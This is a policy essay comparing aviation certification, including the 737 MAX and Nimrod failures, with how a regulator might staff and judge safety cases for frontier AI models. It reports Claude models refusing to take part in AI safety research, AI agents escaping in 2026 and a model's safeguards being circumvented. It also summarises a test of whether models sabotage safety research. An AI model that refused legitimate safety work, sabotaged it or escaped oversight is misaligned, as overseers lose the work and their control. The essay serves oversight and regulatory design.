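An AI model on general release is more like an airliner than a reactor, because a regulator approves one airliner design and the maker then sells hundreds or thousands of copies to airlines whose pilots it doesn't employ. Airliner makers mostly win approval by showing that a design complies with a long list of detailed rules, rather than by writing a safety case. Air traffic control organisations in Britain and much of Europe do write safety cases, and so does the Royal Air Force, whose engineers are preparing one for a new version of the Chinook helicopter, according to Sedlmayr (2025). Buhl and colleagues are therefore only partly right to name aviation, along with nuclear power, as an industry where safety cases are already common.

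The two methods overlap. Whoever wrote a rule about wing strength had reasons to think that a wing that passed the test would not break in flight. The maker doesn't have to repeat those reasons to comply with the rule, but would have to give them in a safety case. In the mailing-list discussion *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, one engineer says that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems.

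### From application to certificate

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new airliner in steps:

1. The maker and the FAA agree which rules apply. These are usually the rules in force when the maker applied, plus special conditions for features that the rules didn't foresee.
2. They agree how the maker will prove compliance with each rule. It may use calculations, laboratory tests, flight tests or a recognised industry standard.
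3. The maker does the work. For example, it shows that the wing can hold one and a half times the greatest load expected in service for three seconds, and that a full cabin can empty in 90 seconds through half the exits. FAA staff, or people acting for the FAA, check the results.
4. The FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design.
5. The maker gets a production certificate by showing that its factory can build accurate copies. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate before it carries passengers.
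6. Once the aircraft is in service, the maker and the airlines report failures. The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair the aircraft or to stop flying it.

Approval and a power to stop therefore work together in aviation, although people often present them as rival policies for AI. A manufacturer that changes an existing design can have the unchanged parts approved under some of the older rules. The Boeing 737 received its certificate in 1967, and Boeing got the 737 MAX approved half a century later as an amendment to that certificate.

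### One in a billion

American rules require any failure condition that could prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely to be "extremely improbable", and no single failure may cause such a condition. Engineers conventionally take this to mean a probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour, a number that comes from guidance, not the rule. The current guidance, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, is voluntary, and a maker may propose another way to show compliance.

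Regulators derived the number from the accident record. Large aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators therefore wanted system faults to cause less than one accident in ten million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last step. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may use up a hundredth of the allowance:

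1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

Less serious failures may happen more often, so a great deal depends on how the maker classifies each one.

| Class | Typical effect | Conventional limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | The crew may not cope; a few people could die | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

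No test programme could confirm the strictest limit. By the rule of three, the maker would need three billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to reach that total.

The maker has to argue from the design instead. It knows from long experience how often pumps, valves and sensors fail, and can calculate how often several would fail together. It can't do this for software, which doesn't wear out, so the industry standard requires stricter development and checking for more critical code. This gives good assurance that the code meets its specification, but the specification itself may be dangerous.

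Even the calculations for hardware depend on someone noticing when a part has failed. Suppose that a main unit and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the crew checks the backup before every four-hour flight, both will be out of action about twice in ten billion hours. If nobody checks the backup for 10,000 hours, there is on average a 5% chance that it has already failed, and both will be out of action about five times in ten million hours, which is 500 times the one-in-a-billion limit.

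The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) tightened safety criteria that dated from 1970. The agency acknowledged that the existing rules did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft with a hidden failure that could combine with another to cause a catastrophe. In 2006, it had asked an expert group to recommend consistent criteria. The group did so in 2010, Europe adopted its recommendations in 2020, and the FAA followed in 2024. The industry could tolerate the 18-year wait partly because aircraft designs change slowly and partly because the FAA could cover the gaps with special conditions.

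Service history supplies what design analysis can't. Strigini (2025) asks us to suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident risk of at most one in ten million per flight, but that 10% turn out much worse, at one in 100. A passenger on a brand-new type then faces a risk of

0.9 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 ≈ 1/1,000.

This is 10,000 times the risk the certificate seems to imply. After 1,000 safe flights, however, the type is very unlikely to be one of the bad ones, and the estimated risk falls to about 1.5 in ten million.

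Flying an aircraft exposes a terrible design quickly, but a bad one can go unnoticed for a long time. An aircraft that averages four crashes per million flights has a 67% chance of completing its first 100,000 flights without a crash. The 737 MAX had roughly that crash rate when regulators grounded it, after two crashes in about half a million flights.

### The software on the 737 MAX

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. When the nose pointed steeply upwards, the engines produced extra lift, and the control column became easier to pull back than the rules allow. To fix this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

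In the original design, MCAS also needed a high g-force reading to activate, and it could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees. Flight tests in 2016 showed that the aircraft needed similar help at low speed, so Boeing dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS now depended on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor was wrong, the software would push the nose down when it shouldn't, and it could do so again five seconds after the pilot corrected it.

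Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major". It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds, using a procedure they already knew for a runaway tail. On that assumption, a false activation would be a nuisance, and the rules did not require the analysis needed for a catastrophic hazard. Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, but it did not reproduce the failed sensor, which would also have set off several other alarms. In an earlier simulator session, in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

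On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a badly calibrated sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. The FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of the existing procedure while Boeing worked on a software fix. That December, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying.

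On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346. Its pilots switched off the tail's electric motor, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the tail back by hand. When they restored power, MCAS activated again. China grounded the MAX the next day. The FAA followed on 13 March, after most other regulators.

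The software had done what its specification required, so more testing against that specification would not have helped. Someone had to question whether the specification was safe and whether its assumptions about how pilots would behave were correct.

### What Boeing's employees approved

Congress lets the FAA delegate findings of compliance to private people. For decades, the FAA appointed individual engineers who worked for manufacturers but answered to the FAA for this work. From 2009, Boeing ran its own unit of such employees. Boeing chose and managed them, and they usually dealt with the FAA through the unit. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, the unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw it. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take the agency roughly 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

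The FAA divided the approval of the MAX into certification plans. According to the transportation department's inspector general, the FAA first delegated 28 of 87 plans to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91, and Boeing employees were approving the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

Inquiries by safety investigators, foreign regulators and a House committee broadly agreed that Boeing had presented MCAS as a small change to an existing system, so the FAA didn't examine it closely. FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn still thought it worked only at high speed. The House committee found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the ten-second test and had not told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of employees in that role reported feeling undue pressure. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived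 the FAA about MCAS.

Delegation alone doesn't explain the failure. An FAA engineer who received the same documents, with the same rating and assumption about pilots, might well have approved them. The transportation secretary's own advisory committee concluded in January 2020 that delegation was basically sound and that the FAA should improve it, not abandon it. American airlines also went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed large numbers of people, and Boeing's unit operated for nearly all of that time. But delegation made it less likely that an outsider would ask why the rating was "major", and the people best placed to tell the FAA about the bad simulator result depended on Boeing for their pay.

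### The 2020 reform law and delegation since

The MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months. In the version that returned in November 2020, MCAS compares readings from both sensors, activates only once for each event, and can't overpower the pilot. Pilots also have to train for it in a simulator.

The following month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It made several changes to delegation:

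- The FAA itself must approve each employee who will act for it.
- A manager who interferes with such an employee breaks the law.
- Makers must tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA may not delegate a finding about a new critical feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond.

The FAA's guidance on safety assessments, which cites the act, now asks makers for clear records of failure modes and of pilots' response times.

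The law did not remove the pressure entirely. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the law reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that made retaliation harder, but that managers could still punish members through pay or the order of layoffs. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a series of violations. It alleged that in one case a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX the member had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

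By then, the FAA had also taken back some of the work. It stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019, and for the larger 787 in 2022 because of production faults. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because factory workers had not refitted four bolts, and the FAA capped production. The FAA renewed Boeing's general authority for three years from June 2025, so Boeing employees still make findings for the FAA in 2026. Since September 2025, it has also let Boeing issue some of the airworthiness certificates again, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks.

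The power to take back delegated work is probably the most useful part of the arrangement for an AI regulator to copy. The FAA could take back one kind of approval from Boeing, leave the rest delegated, and return it gradually. A regulator that could only license a developer or shut it down would lack this intermediate step.

### The Nimrod and its safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew couldn't reach and that had no fire suppression. The aircraft's safety case had been finished only the year before.

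Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, described his findings in a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). Design changes decades earlier had put hot pipes close to places where fuel could leak, and crews had grown used to leaks. The ministry paid the manufacturer to write the safety case, but few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew the case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although its writers had not dealt properly with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed XV230.

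*Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the review's finding that the Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The review also found that those involved assumed throughout that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A long service record ought to be some of the best evidence in aviation, but here it became a reason to stop looking for hazards. Those writing the safety case should have asked how often fuel had come close to a hot pipe, rather than counting the years without a disaster.

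BAE Systems drew up the case with a team at the defence ministry. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that QinetiQ, a company hired as independent adviser, had endorsed the work without properly checking it. This should worry anyone who hopes that private AI auditors will catch a developer's mistakes.

Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable", although some people read his review as a verdict against them. He concluded that XV230 would not have been lost if the writers had prepared its safety case with proper skill and care. This is hard to prove but plausible here, because a hot pipe near a fuel leak is the kind of hazard a competent engineer would notice by looking.

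### Leveson's critique

Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, thinks the fault lies partly in the method. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe, and objects that people making such an argument will look for evidence that supports it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. The writer knows the case has to conclude that the system is safe, and the company will lose money if it doesn't. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) groups confirmation bias with two problems that Feakins and colleagues warn of in AI safety cases, which are starting too late and becoming mere paperwork.

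The 737 MAX suggests that confirmation bias is a problem beyond safety cases. Boeing did not have to write a safety case in the British sense, yet it assumed that pilots would react in time, tested this in a way that was likely to confirm it, and had a contrary result that never reached the FAA. In 2014, Peter Ladkin, a safety researcher based in Germany, had asked on a mailing list (*The Next Accident Awaits*) why the engineers who make findings for the FAA did not suffer badly from confirmation bias if it was such a big problem. Four years later, some of them apparently did. This weakens the argument for preferring detailed rules to safety cases, but it supports Leveson's more general point that people who want to finish a product are poor judges of its dangers.

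Defenders of safety cases mostly accept the danger and propose ways to reduce it. Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil platforms after Piper Alpha, relies on independent challenge. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he writes that British and Australian regulators work so hard to challenge the cases they receive because of confirmation bias. He also disputes Leveson's unsourced remark that offshore oil and some other industries using safety cases have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson helped to design both countries' systems, so he isn't neutral, but he is right that a comparison of regimes should include the quality of the regulator, since a reviewer can be one in name only, as Nimrod's was.

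Hawkins would have the engineer challenge the argument while writing it. After each step, the engineer looks for reasons it might be false and deals with them before taking the next. In his example, the engineer starts from the claim that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use, divides it into claims about too much insulin, too little insulin and infection, and treats each claim as a proposal to test. An independent reviewer then examines the finished argument, and the company updates it when the pump or its use changes.

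Hawkins also wants to separate the argument about risk from the argument for trusting the evidence. For MCAS, the risk argument would have been that a false activation was tolerable because pilots would correct it in four seconds. A separate argument would have been needed to show why four seconds was realistic, and the ten-second test would have been an obvious objection. Somebody would have had the job of looking for that test, although the method couldn't have forced a colleague to disclose it.

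Haddon-Cave complained of reports padded to justify an invoice and of diagrams several yards long. He wanted "risk cases" that were succinct, easy to understand and written in-house by people who know the aircraft, with front-line crews heavily involved. The Ministry of Defence kept the name "safety case", but his advice addresses a real weakness, because a reviewer with a month to read 2,000 pages will mostly check that the sections are there. A short case for a frontier model would have to leave out most of the evidence, though, so reviewers would still need access to it.

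His advice is also in tension with the lesson of the MAX. The Nimrod's safety case failed partly because its writers had too little contact with the people who used the aircraft. The employees who approved MCAS knew their aircraft well, but they worked for the company that wanted to sell it. Having insiders write the case and outsiders attack it could address both problems, but only if the outsiders can find the relevant facts without relying on the insiders to mention them.

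Nobody has good evidence that any of these remedies is enough. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who favour safety cases, admit in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020) that the evidence for their value is poor and that confirmation bias is a credible objection. They add that most other safety methods have the same problem, so safety cases should be compared with the alternatives. Wilkinson cites a 2003 review of the British offshore regime, which found that having to write a case led some companies to think about their operations in a structured way for the first time. That is a real benefit, but it is little evidence that safety cases would help developers who already employ large safety teams.

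### What an AI regulator could borrow

The mistakes behind the MAX have close parallels in AI. Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful without changing its hazard rating. This is a good argument for making an AI model's rating lapse when the model gets new tools, which a regulator could require without waiting for better science.

Assumptions about how people will respond also need checking. Boeing counted on a pilot to react within seconds amid several alarms. AI developers count on an engineer to notice an alert and stop a training run, which took two and a half hours in OpenAI's case. A regulator that asks for shutdown drills should ask for unannounced ones with realistic false alarms, and should base the limit on the slow responses, not the average.

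If a government delegated part of an AI review to a developer's own staff, it could copy the 2020 law almost word for word. The agency would approve each reviewer, check the main assumptions itself before delegating anything, and punish managers who interfered. It should probably also control the reviewers' pay and dismissal, since the 2024 panel found that Boeing's control over these was a weakness. AI companies have far fewer people who could do the job than Boeing's 1,500. A reviewer dismissed by one lab could expect to look for work at one of a few competitors, which is another reason to keep quiet.

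The one-in-a-billion standard is much harder to transfer to AI because, as with the nuclear thresholds, nobody has the failure rates needed to place a frontier model on the scale. If a regulator demanded a number anyway, the developer would have to invent most of the inputs.

AI developers can learn about common failures faster than aircraft makers can, because a popular model may handle more requests in a day than an airliner type makes flights in its whole life. Staged release works for the same reason as Strigini's first 1,000 flights. But the operating record applies only to a particular version with particular tools and users, and developers replace models within months. The record is also least informative about the rare, deliberate attacks that worry people most, because an attacker can wait until the model is widely available.

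Aviation has also learned from its disasters, with losses that society has been willing to accept. A crash kills at most a few hundred people, investigators recover the wreckage, and regulators change the rule for every similar aircraft. Approval of the MAX failed, but investigators and regulators still caught the error after two crashes. Learning from accidents might be tolerable for AI failures of similar size, but not for the irreversible ones that lead people to propose approval.

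## What a regulator needs to judge a safety case

If it is unacceptable to discover that a model is dangerous only after a disaster, someone has to find the mistake in its safety case beforehand. The FAA had the authority to refuse to certify the 737 MAX but missed the problem because the staff who made the decision didn't know how powerful MCAS had become. An AI regulator would need enough skill and access to find such problems, and enough independence to act on them.

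### The reviewer's tasks

A reviewer has six main tasks, which need different people and powers.

| Task | People | Access, computing and security | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the argument | Safety engineers, machine learning researchers, specialists in biology and hacking | The whole case, including trade secrets; clearance to read classified threat reports | Demand the unredacted text |
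| Rerun key tests | Engineers who can get a model's best work out of it | The model with and without its safeguards; computing for long tests of agents | Require access before release |
| Inspect training and incident records | Data engineers and investigators | Training logs, rewards, alerts and incident reports, on site if necessary | Enter, copy, and make companies keep records |
| Question staff | Interviewers who know the work | Private meetings with engineers as well as managers | Require answers and protect those who give them |
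| Commission hostile review | Outside attackers, and someone to write the case against release | The same access as the regulator's own testers | Share confidential material with contractors |
| Refuse | Senior officials and lawyers | A written record of the reasons | Hold the model back and defend the decision in court |

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much a safety review depends on access. SecureBio, a private group that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's flagship model before its launch. OpenAI supplied several versions, including one with the outer filter off and one with no biological safeguards. With the filter off, an early version rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening, although earlier models had refused them. With every safeguard on, the model refused them all, so a tester who had only the version meant for customers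 would not have seen that one layer of protection was almost missing. OpenAI then produced an updated version that refused every request even with the filter off.

OpenAI chose to give this access, but a regulator would need a legal right to it. The regulator would also need to check that the model it tested is the one that goes on sale. It can do this by comparing hashes of the weights files, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the file. Developers change filters and instructions more often than weights, so the check has to cover those too.

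Deciding where to run the tests is harder. If officials copy a model onto their own machines, they need security good enough to keep out foreign intelligence services, since a version without safeguards would be a very attractive target for theft. If they use the developer's machines, the developer may see the test questions and could train later models on them. That risk is probably acceptable for most tests, because officials can write new questions. But for tests that draw on secret knowledge of weapons, the government needs its own secure facility. Sexton points out that private auditors would find it harder than a government agency to use classified information.

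A regulator that reruns a test also needs the skill to interpret the result. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports tests of whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. The tests found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to take part in safety research at all. Refusing a task isn't sabotage, but it doesn't show that the model would do the task honestly, and someone who read only the headline result would count those trials as reassuring.

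Records and interviews would probably have helped most with the failures of 2026. Two OpenAI employees had warned executives about security months before the agents escaped, and a reviewer who met engineers in private might have heard the same warning. Engineers will speak frankly only if the law punishes companies that retaliate against them, and some won't speak frankly even with that protection.

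Refusing a safety case takes the least technical skill and perhaps the most courage. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". An official who blocks a flagship product can expect pressure from the company's lawyers and possibly from a minister who wants economic growth. The official is more likely to stand by the refusal if ministers can't easily dismiss the head of the agency and the agency can afford a long court case.

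### Staff and budgets

The public bodies that test AI are much smaller than the regulators they might one day resemble. The figures below for the older regulators and the EU AI Office are rounded and mostly date from 2024 or 2025.

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Remit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, United States | $15 million would pay for about 50 at most | $15 million | Voluntary testing, standards |
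| AISI, Britain | Over 100 technical experts | About £67 million before the latest increase | Voluntary testing, research, grants |
| EU AI Office | More than 125, including lawyers and policy staff | Part of the Commission's budget | Enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, plus policy and support for industry |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, United States | About 2,800 | Just under $1 billion | 94 power reactors, fuel, waste, and radioactive material in medicine and industry |
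| Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain | About 700 | Roughly £100 million | About 35 licensed sites, including their security, and transport of nuclear material |
| FAA Aircraft Certification Service, United States | About 1,500 | Part of an aviation safety budget of about $1.8 billion | Designs and production of aircraft, engines and parts, and problems found in service |

CAISI's budget comes from Sexton, and the staff limit assumes $300,000 per employee and no spending on computing. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave AISI's headcount in an October speech (Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) says the government had allocated £400 million until the end of the decade, and AISI's yearly figure divides that by six. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious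 plan for AI* (2026) has since announced another £120 million, without specifying over how many years.

Nuclear regulators employ thousands of people, but most of them don't review new designs. They inspect existing plants or handle waste, security and hospital equipment, so their numbers don't show that an AI regulator would need thousands too. The FAA's headcount, by contrast, understates the work involved, because manufacturers' employees do much of the checking.

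The comparison also depends on whether we count staff per developer or per model. Britain's nuclear regulator has about 20 staff for each licensed site. If AISI divided 100 experts among six leading developers, it would have about 17 for each, a similar ratio. But if those developers and a few others release 20 major models a year, AISI has five experts per model, who also have research to do. AI reviewers have to learn a new model every few months, whereas a nuclear inspector can use knowledge of one reactor for years.

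The comparison also leaves out the regulators of hospitals, banks and other users of AI. The Tony Blair Institute contrasted AISI's £400 million with the £10 million the government had given existing regulators to build their AI skills. If the easiest safety cases to approve are for a model doing one defined job, as the nuclear work suggests, much of the shortfall in capacity is at these regulators.

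### How many reviewers would approval take?

A rough calculation is more useful than copying another regulator's headcount. The number of reviewers is

(cases per year × reviewers per case × weeks per case) ÷ weeks a year that each reviewer spends on cases.

Suppose developers submit 20 major models a year and the regulator gives each one a team of 15. Three people could work on each of biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control. Two safety engineers would examine the argument, two investigators would take the records and interviews, and the team would also have a security specialist and a leader. SecureBio had access for 18 days before delivering its final report, covering one kind of risk and no company records, so eight weeks for the whole job seems reasonable. After leave, training and research, each reviewer has 32 weeks for cases. The regulator then needs

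20 × 15 × 8 ÷ 32 = 75 reviewers.

If each reviewer needs one colleague in management, law, security or software, the regulator needs 150 staff in total. At $300,000 each, including pensions and offices, they cost $45 million a year. Computing and outside testers add $1 million per case, bringing the annual cost to $65 million, or $3.25 million per case.

All these inputs are guesses. The table changes one at a time and leaves the others alone.

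| Assumption | Low | Central | High | Yearly cost, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per year | 10 | 20 | 200 | $33 million to $650 million |
| Reviewers per case | 8 | 15 | 30 | $44 million to $110 million |
| Weeks per case | 4 | 8 | 16 | $43 million to $110 million |
| Cost per employee | $200,000 | $300,000 | $800,000 | $50 million to $140 million |
| Computing and outside testers per case | $200,000 | $1 million | $5 million | $49 million to $145 million |

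The number of cases matters most, because nobody has settled what counts as one. Twenty a year might cover the main launches. If every substantial update, new tool and large training run needed its own approval, there could easily be 200, and the regulator would need 750 reviewers. I doubt 750 suitable people are available at any salary a government would pay. If 180 of the 200 cases were updates that needed only a short follow-up review, with a tenth of the work, the cost would fall from $650 million to about $124 million. But reviewers would need a reliable way to tell a small change from one that only looks small, as Boeing's change to MCAS did.

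The central estimate also leaves no spare capacity, because about three cases would be under review at once on average, which is all that 75 reviewers can handle alongside their other duties. Developers tend to release models in response to one another, so six cases could arrive in the same month. The regulator would have to delay some, rush them all, or keep spare staff who do research in quiet months. Keeping spare staff is probably best, since the research would also help them stay up to date.

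On these assumptions, CAISI's present budget would cover four or five cases a year. The $100 million that Sexton wants Congress to authorize, which the America First Policy Institute also supports, would cover about 30. AISI already has more technical experts than the 75 in the estimate, but it would have to stop most of its research to have them review safety cases. A rich country could afford approval, at least for the main launches, but would find it harder to hire the right people and keep them independent.

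### Pay, fees and conflicts of interest

AISI has recruited well for a government body. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical people into government despite paying less than industry. AISI's job adverts in 2025 offered up to about £145,000, while leading labs can pay experienced researchers several times as much. People seem to accept lower pay for interesting work and a chance to influence policy. A regulator that gave them only forms to check would lose this recruiting advantage, which is another reason to let reviewers do research.

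The maximum on the ordinary US federal pay scale was a little below $200,000 in 2025. Congress has let several financial regulators set higher pay, and it could do the same for an AI regulator. The regulator probably still couldn't match the labs' pay, but it needs people who are good at finding flaws rather than the best inventors of new models, and some of those people may prefer that job.

Secondments, in which a company lends the government an employee for a year or two, bring in current knowledge quickly. But seconded employees expect to go back, and will hesitate to embarrass a future manager. The regulator can keep them off their own employer's cases, but they would then be judging its competitors, and delaying a competitor also helps their employer. Former employees who still own shares have the same conflict of interest, since someone with OpenAI stock could gain from approving an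 OpenAI model or blocking an Anthropic one. New reviewers should therefore sell their shares before they start or, if the company is private and they can't sell, put them in a trust that someone else controls.

The pool of experts is so small that these conflicts are already appearing. The chair of ARIA, a public research funder, was keeping that post while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic, and in September 2026 the chair of the House of Commons science committee wrote to Narayan about it. The committee chair asked what assessment officials had made beforehand, and whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by staying out of particular decisions. ARIA doesn't regulate anyone, but at a body that could delay a company's main product, some conflicts would clearly be too serious to manage that way.

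An AI regulator could charge developers for its work, as nuclear regulators do. A fee of $3.25 million per case would be small next to the cost of training a frontier model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug application. But a regulator funded by application fees loses income when it persuades a company to hold a model back. A yearly levy on every large developer avoids this. The legislature should set the levy for several years at a time, so that a company angry about a refusal can't quickly get the regulator's budget cut.

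A regulator needs to take more care with payment in kind than with payment in cash. The British government's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. This may be a good bargain for a research laboratory, but a regulator funded this way would depend on two of the companies it judged for access to models it needed for its work. The law could instead require developers to provide free access for testing, so that they couldn't threaten to withdraw it.

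Resident inspectors would shorten each review because the review team would start with someone who already knows how the company works. The American nuclear regulator usually keeps at least two at each power plant and moves them after seven years at most. Two at each of six AI developers would add only 12 people to the estimate. The inspectors could attend shutdown drills, read incident logs as they appear, and tell the review team about upcoming launches.

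Outside experts can supply rare skills that a regulator needs for only a few weeks a year. The main difficulty is that groups like SecureBio and METR currently depend on developers for early access to models. If the regulator hires them and guarantees the access, they have less reason to keep a developer happy. There will still be few such groups, and one that helped a company design its safeguards shouldn't attack those safeguards for the regulator.

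### How well experts and AI models judge safety work

The estimate so far depends on 15 competent people reaching the right answer in eight weeks, and there is surprisingly little evidence about whether they would. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent the same 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and each rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. A regulator should do better, because conference reviewers have little time and have to reject most papers, but two groups of experts could still reach opposite decisions about the same safety case.

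The closest recent evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests how often the better of two proposals for AI safety experiments is correctly identified. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs for which the researchers had marked their judgements as strongly confident. They estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

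Fable's score is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. It corresponds to about 55 of the 92 pairs, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about once in 26 attempts.

The human score is not very reassuring either. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in a thousand is dangerous, and that a regulator correctly identifies 77% of dangerous models and 77% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would refuse about 230 safe ones and have a 77% chance of refusing the dangerous one, so only about one refusal in 300 would be correct. A majority vote of three such reviewers would raise both rates from 77% to 87% if they made their mistakes independently, but people with the same training who read the same document tend to miss the same things.

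A regulator shouldn't take these numbers literally, because choosing between research proposals is only a rough proxy for judging a safety case:

- The right answer in TASTE is what experienced researchers prefer. Baig and colleagues don't measure whether the preferred experiment later turned out to be more useful, so an unusual but correct judgement counts as an error.
- Researchers compare two proposals. A regulator usually has one case and must decide whether it meets a standard, which may be harder when nobody has set the standard.
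- A safety case comes with test results, records and people to question. In a comment under the LessWrong version of *TASTE*, one reader doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion.
- The writer of a research proposal has little to gain by hiding a flaw, while a developer may have billions of dollars at stake.

With more evidence and time, reviewers could do better on a real case than on TASTE, but they could also do worse because there is no standard and the developer has a motive to hide flaws. Either way, the discussion stage is worth copying. Reviewers could score a case separately, discuss it and then revise their scores, which would also leave a record of each reviewer's doubts.

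AI tools can still help if the regulator chooses their tasks carefully. A model could search 2,000 pages for numbers that contradict each other, or a year of alerts for ones that nobody answered. A person can check each of these findings in minutes, but would have to redo the review to check a model's conclusion that the whole argument is sound. The regulator should therefore use models to find faults, and never treat a failure to find any as approval. It also shouldn't rely on the developer's own model, which might share the faults of the one under review or, in the worst case, help to conceal them.

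### Should AISI become the regulator?

Britain's AISI already has much of the expertise needed to judge a safety case, but people disagree about whether it should have the power to refuse approval. The Tony Blair Institute argued in 2024 that AISI should become an independent statutory body but "should not become a regulator", because companies and other countries trust it as a neutral source of technical advice. It said AISI should instead develop tests and standards for other bodies to use. A new regulator for frontier AI might eventually be necessary, but the people the Tony Blair Institute consulted disagreed about whether to create one soon or wait for a later law.

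ControlAI, a campaign group, wants AISI to become an independent regulator with authority to enforce safety standards. It proposes the same change in the United States, where the agency would move out of the Commerce Department. Britain had earlier planned a smaller change. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the government said it would put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, but AISI still has no legal power to access a model.

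The best evidence for keeping the roles apart comes from aviation. In 1975 the FAA invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but many didn't trust the agency that could take away their licences. NASA took over the scheme the following year. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns, and pilots now send it a great many reports. Ritchie gave much the same reason for keeping AISI separate from a regulator.

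Events in the autumn of 2026 weaken the case for relying on trust. In September, Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading American labs to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days. AISI had no enforcement powers that could have made the labs wary of it, yet it still lost access because a foreign government asked. A British law might not have prevented this, since an American company would probably obey the White House first. But with such a law, Britain could have replied that no model could be sold there until AISI had seen it, which would have given the companies a commercial reason to argue Britain's side in Washington.

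Separation also has a drawback, because a regulator with few experts of its own may act without consulting the people who have the expertise. Sexton reports that the June order against Fable 5 came after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The US department that issued the order had its own testers, but apparently they did not raise the alarm.

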